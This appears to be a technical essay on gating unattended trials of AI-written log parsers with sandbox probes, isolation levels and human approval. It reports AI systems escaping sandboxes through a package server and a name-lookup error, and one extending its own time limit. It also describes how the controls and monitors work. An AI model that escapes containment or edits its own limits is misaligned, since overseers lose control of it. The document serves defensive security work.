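A few weeks without a harmful candidate is weaker evidence for relaxing the boundary than people tend to expect. If one candidate in a thousand were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 3,000 clean trials, which take six nights, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful candidates is below about 1 in 1,000. A rate just under that limit would still give a 39% chance of at least one harmful candidate each night.

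The nightly chance of harm is below 1% only if the rate is below about 1 in 50,000. Showing this with the same confidence takes roughly 149,000 clean trials, or 298 nights. The same ratio applies to longer periods, so showing that the chance of harm in a year is below 1% would take 298 clean years.

Even these figures rest on assumptions that are too strong. One model writes all the parsers, often with only small differences between them, so 3,000 trials may amount to far fewer independent tests. A new model version or a new kind of log can suddenly change the rate. The figures also leave out any harm the company didn't notice.

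A probe gives more direct evidence because it attempts the forbidden action every time. If the network restriction is missing, one probe in each place can reveal this on the first night, however rarely candidates attempt network access.

### Writing a requirement that someone can check

"Candidates run in a sandbox" is a poor requirement, because two engineers could disagree about whether a set-up meets it. A checkable requirement has six parts, shown here for three things the company wants to protect.

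| Part | Log data | The host's memory | The scorer and its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | Customers' addresses in the sample logs | The memory that the controller and other trials need | The scoring program and the correct tables |
| Forbidden effect | A candidate sends any of the data to an outside address | A candidate uses more than 4 GiB | A candidate reads or changes either one |
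| Enforcing mechanism | The virtual machine has no network card | The virtual machine has a fixed memory size, with a control group around it | Both stay on the host, outside the virtual machine |
| Probe | Contact the company's test server and look up a name in its domain | Fill memory in small steps, up to 5 GiB | Search for a random marker that the company stores beside the answers |
| Expected result | Both attempts fail, and the test server, which is known to be running, records nothing | The probe ends before it reaches 5 GiB | The probe finds no marker, and the scorer's fingerprint is unchanged |
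| Owner | The engineer responsible for the launcher | The engineer responsible for the host | The engineer responsible for the tests |

The requirement defines the forbidden effect by its harm and names no product, so the company can replace Firecracker without rewriting the requirement. The isolation mechanism has to work below the harness. NVIDIA points out that a harness can inspect a command before it runs but cannot monitor what happens once a subprocess starts. A permitted program can then call a forbidden one, and a filter on command names will miss the second program.

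The owner is a named person who has to act when the probe fails. Without an owner, an engineer who sees a failed probe may assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

Some conditions, such as the absence of undiscovered flaws in Firecracker, have no adequate probe. The company should list them separately as assumptions, each with an owner who follows the security announcements and can stop the nightly runs.

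### Three levels for the log parsers

The following table is a worked proposal for the example company. It is not a published standard, and another builder may need different values.

| | Level 1: a person reads each candidate | Level 2: unattended, with trusted inputs | Level 3: unattended, with untrusted inputs or a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An engineer asks for one parser and reads it before its first run | Nightly trials on logs that the company generated itself | Nightly trials on real web server logs, or of tools that call an outside service |
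| Minimum boundary | A plain child process | A worker under Landlock and seccomp, or a container | A new small virtual machine for each trial, with the worker inside it |
| What the machine may hold | Nothing secret, and only files the company can restore | No credentials and no repository | The same, and no cloud role or access to internal services |
| Account | The account that runs the controller | A separate account for each place | A separate account inside and outside each virtual machine |
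| Limits | Time and output | Time, output, memory, processors, processes and disk | The same, and a budget for any paid calls |
| Network | Permitted, but the reader rejects code that uses it without need | None | None, or a few fixed operations through a broker |
| Workspace | A new directory with copies of the input | A disposable workspace | A disposable workspace that ends with the virtual machine |
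| Scoring | A separate process, with an engineer looking at the result | A separate process, with answers that the candidate can't read | The same |
| Probes | The time and output limits, after each change to the launcher | All of them, every night and after each change | The same, with false keys left in place during real trials |
| Permission to run | The engineer's reading | The gate | The gate |

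A plain child process is acceptable only at level 1. The person who reads the code before it runs should already have rejected any that visibly deletes files or opens connections it doesn't need. Most of the remaining faults are likely to be crashes, hangs and wrong answers, which a child process with a time limit contains. It doesn't prevent a deletion or leak that the person overlooked, so the account that runs the code must not have access to anything whose loss or exposure would be unacceptable to the company.

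Level 1 also requires the engineer to read the whole candidate carefully before its first run and again after every change. The candidate may use only packages the company has already approved, because nobody will read a large package for one parser. Watching the trials is not enough, since a program can delete a directory before anyone reacts. If the engineer can't follow the code, the candidate should run at level 3.

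At level 2, "trusted inputs" covers everything the model reads while writing a candidate and everything the candidate reads during its trial. Reading package descriptions from the internet, for example, would disqualify a run. Trusted inputs make a planted instruction unlikely, but the candidate may still contain bugs or score shortcuts. A candidate that exploits a kernel flaw at this level could take over the host, so the host must hold no secrets.

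The log-parsing company is at level 3 even though its parsers need no network, because strangers write part of every web server log. It could move most of its trials to level 2 by running them on artificial logs. But parsers that do well on those may still fail on real ones, so the best few would need a second trial at level 3.

### The gate, step by step

The gate is the mechanism that keeps automated authoring switched off until the requirements hold:

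1. Automated authoring is off by default. A new installation starts with it off, and so does a controller that has lost its records.
2. The controller runs every probe in all eight places, along with the parser it already trusts.
3. It records the result of each probe, the exact error message and the time. It also records the versions and fingerprints of the kernels, Firecracker, the base image, the launcher, the limits and the scorer.
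4. A named person reads the record and approves one level for that exact configuration, until a fixed date. The approver shouldn't be the engineer who built the set-up.
5. Before each night's work, the controller repeats the probes and reads the new results. It starts the first candidate only if every required probe passed, the fingerprints match the approved ones and the approval is still valid. If a result is missing, unreadable or "unknown", the gate stays shut.
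6. The gate shuts again when a component changes, the approval expires or an incident occurs. An incident could be a forbidden action that succeeded, a false key in a result, or an alert that nobody can explain.

Probe results could be valid for 24 hours and an approval for 90 days. If nothing changed, a person would approve about four times a year, while the controller would check every night. HumanEval's runner is also off by default because a line is disabled, but anyone can switch it on without showing that a sandbox exists.

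After an ordinary change or an expired approval, trials in progress can finish. After an incident, the controller should end every trial immediately and keep the workspaces as evidence. It should also suspend every extension accepted since the last night when all the probes passed, along with every later version derived from those extensions. It can find those later versions only if it has recorded each version's parent.

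OpenAI proposes a comparable rule for training. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI wants developers to be able to find all later uses of a misaligned model, such as data it produced or work it graded, so that they can remove its influence.

The nightly run is so short that it needs an automatic stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The log-parsing company tries up to 480 of its 500 candidates in 30 minutes, so the same rule would let nearly the whole queue finish. Its controller should stop the run before an engineer investigates.

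OpenAI has since built a faster control. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it stops further model output in a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has built no stop function of its own. Similarly, the company's controller can end a virtual machine without cooperation from the program inside.

### What the loop must not be able to edit

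A gate is useless if the candidates or the model that writes them can change the gate's record, the limits or the scorer. The AI Scientist, for example, tried to extend its own time limit. A model can also make a bad change to a limit without trying to get around it.

Xu reports such a case in the experiment on self-rewriting harnesses. GPT-5.6 Luna added a function that deleted older parts of the conversation to save space. The agent lost information it needed, so its runs took longer. Luna attributed the longer runs to useless repetition and cut the retained history from 480,000 to 48,000 characters over the next three rounds. The final harness scored 9.23 points below the starting version.

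The model could make these changes because it was allowed to edit almost the whole harness. Xu kept the safeguards outside the harness. A fixed interface called the model, executed its commands and recorded each run, and a separate check accepted edits only to the harness. The model also could not change the sandboxes, the network limits or the scan for cheating.

Xu recommends the same separation for deployed systems, and a review of the evolved code before use. That review comes after the trials, so it doesn't protect the machine that runs them. The network limits also left a few sites open, such as package registries. In the July incident at OpenAI, the agents got out through a package server. Xu doesn't describe any test of the safeguards.

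The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the loop may propose, but not carry out, changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or the requirement for human review. A person must approve any such change before it takes effect. The survey also recommends sandboxed evaluation, a fixed set of regression tests and a recorded reason for each change. It gives no procedure for checking that the sandbox works.

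In the example, the gate's record, the limits and the scorer should belong to an account that neither the harness nor any trial can use. If the model proposes a longer time limit, the controller can save the proposal as text for an engineer to read in the morning.

The engineer's approval shouldn't be a button in the harness, because pressing it could become a habit. NVIDIA takes this position on changes to an agent's configuration files. The user must make them by hand, and the program should not offer an option to approve them.

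The company can test this separation too, with a probe that tries to overwrite the gate's record from inside a trial. An engineer can also damage a copy of the record, install it in a test set-up and check that the controller refuses to start.

### Published controls for coding agents

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, rated three controls as mandatory and six as recommended in its January 2026 guidance. The team wrote the guidance for coding agents with a user nearby, so several of the controls need to be stricter for unattended trials.

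| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Change for unattended trials |
|---|---|---|
| Block network traffic except to known-good places | Mandatory | Block all of it for the log parsers |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | None |
| Block writing to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Include the gate, the limits and the scorer |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Mandatory, with approved packages as a read-only exception |
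| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Mandatory for everything that runs a candidate |
| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Mandatory at level 3 |
| Ask the user each time an action needs an exception | Recommended | Refuse the action, because nobody is there to ask |
| Supply secrets from outside, so that the agent doesn't hold them | Recommended | Supply none to the log parsers |
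| Clear out the sandbox so that code and secrets don't accumulate | Recommended | Use a new workspace for every trial |

NVIDIA's list doesn't include limits on memory, processes or spending, or requirements for tests or owners. The guidance also leaves the user to deal with wrong or manipulated output from AI tools, and in automated authoring that output is the next program to run.

The list also doesn't set a required strength for each control. The 0-to-4 scale that Coder's chief executive recommended in TechRadar is an attempt to measure that strength. The blogger georgebuilds, who created the scale, divides a sandbox into seven layers in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over destructive actions, and records. Each layer gets one score for how hard the protection is to bypass and another for how finely a builder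 can adjust it.

Separate scores reveal gaps that a single rating would hide. E2B, a cloud sandbox based on Firecracker, gets the highest strength score, 4, for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets stored in environment variables. georgebuilds considers the most common set-up to be a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and warns that it creates a false sense of security.

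To close gaps, georgebuilds suggests combining products and taking the best score in each layer. This works only if both products enclose the same program. A tool that protects an agent's commands does not protect a plugin that runs outside it. One suggested combination, Claude Code with a tool called nono, does not cover resource limits, which could be tolerable for one supervised agent but not for 500 unattended trials.

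TechRadar adds that the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. That threshold is too low for level 3. The same article estimates that network protection in the July incident scored 2, and it failed. A virtual machine without a network card or secrets would score 4 for both network and credentials, because there is nothing inside for the candidate to use.

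The taxonomy has no layer for responding to a sandbox failure, such as an emergency stop or the replacement of exposed keys. It also doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person, and most of its product scores come from documentation instead of tests. It helps a builder choose a set-up, but because of these gaps it can't replace the company's own probes.

A few products can be set not to run without isolation. Claude Code's setting for this is `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which Anthropic suggests for organisations that require sandboxing as a security gate. An administrator can enforce sandboxing for every developer through centrally managed settings.

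Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* makes an argument similar to the one for the gate, saying that isolation matters most when Claude works with fewer prompts or runs unattended. It says users who switch off the permission prompts should always work inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox software, with hooks and helper servers inside as well.

The setting fails closed only when the sandbox is unavailable. It would not detect a sandbox that starts and then fails to enforce one of its rules, so the company would still need its probes.

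### OpenAI's conditions for training runs

Training a very large model, like a trial run of generated code, can cause harm before anyone decides whether to keep the result, though the risk is much greater than with a log parser. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability, its highest risk level.

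After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security, it later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. Many workloads were still waiting for a secure environment in August. This is the clearest published example of a developer suspending such work after an incident and then letting it resume one workload at a time.

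It didn't prevent the next failure, on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the name-lookup configuration to get limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company's network probe checks for this kind of gap, but too few details are public to tell whether such a probe would have caught OpenAI's mistake.

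Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its attempts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

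Several of the proposed guidelines would suit a much smaller system:

- Developers store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).
- They let models from the training run attack the sandbox, and also test every service the model can contact, including caches.
- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the case and for the response to incidents.
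- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

The log-parsing company could let the owner of any requirement veto the approval, without needing a committee. It could also ask a model to write parsers designed to break the rules, as long as those trials run on a machine with no secrets or network access. These parsers would supplement the fixed probes with attempts the engineers hadn't thought of.

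OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the idea beyond training, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI says it learned from the July incident not to rely on sandboxing alone. It now combines sandboxes, virtual machines and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and has its strongest models continuously try to escape.

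These publications describe processes but contain few results that an outsider could check, and OpenAI judges its own cases. In late 2026 its leaders proposed requiring every company to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models exceed a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). A small company has the same weakness of judging its own work if one engineer writes the requirements, runs the probes and approves the result.

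### Would a strict gate slow the work or invite bypasses?

Strict conditions take time and money. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's higher standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays, and that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. People under pressure may also look for a way around the conditions. Claude Code, for example, has an option with "dangerously" in its name that skips its permission prompts.

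A gate for trial runs should slow work much less than permission prompts do, because it needs a person's approval only a few times a year. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* claims that sandboxing improves both security and productivity. Anthropic sells the product, but its figure of 84% fewer permission requests makes the productivity claim plausible. For the log-parsing company, the probes and virtual machines add only minutes to each night's work, far less than reading every candidate would.

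False alarms are a more serious problem. The company runs 80 probes and checks each night. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing for an irrelevant reason, such as a test server that was briefly down, the gate would stay shut on 7.7% of nights, or about 28 times a year. Engineers who see that many false alarms will soon write a way to override the gate.

The company can reduce false alarms without weakening the gate. The controller may repeat an inconclusive probe once, so that temporary problems very rarely close the gate. It must never repeat a probe whose forbidden action succeeded, because a second attempt might hide an intermittent fault. If a fault, such as a wrong account permission, clearly affects only one of the eight places, an engineer can close that place and open the others, and the night's work would take about 36 minutes instead of 31.

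Engineers also need a legitimate way to do urgent work while the gate is shut. They can always fall back to level 1, on a machine with nothing valuable, and read the few parsers they need that day. If the company also permits overrides, each should include a name and a reason and expire the next morning, and the harness must be unable to grant one. Frequent overrides would suggest that a probe or a requirement needs fixing.

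The objection holds for small workloads. A team that needs five new parsers a month can read them in ten minutes, so building and maintaining a gate for automated authoring would take more time than it saved.
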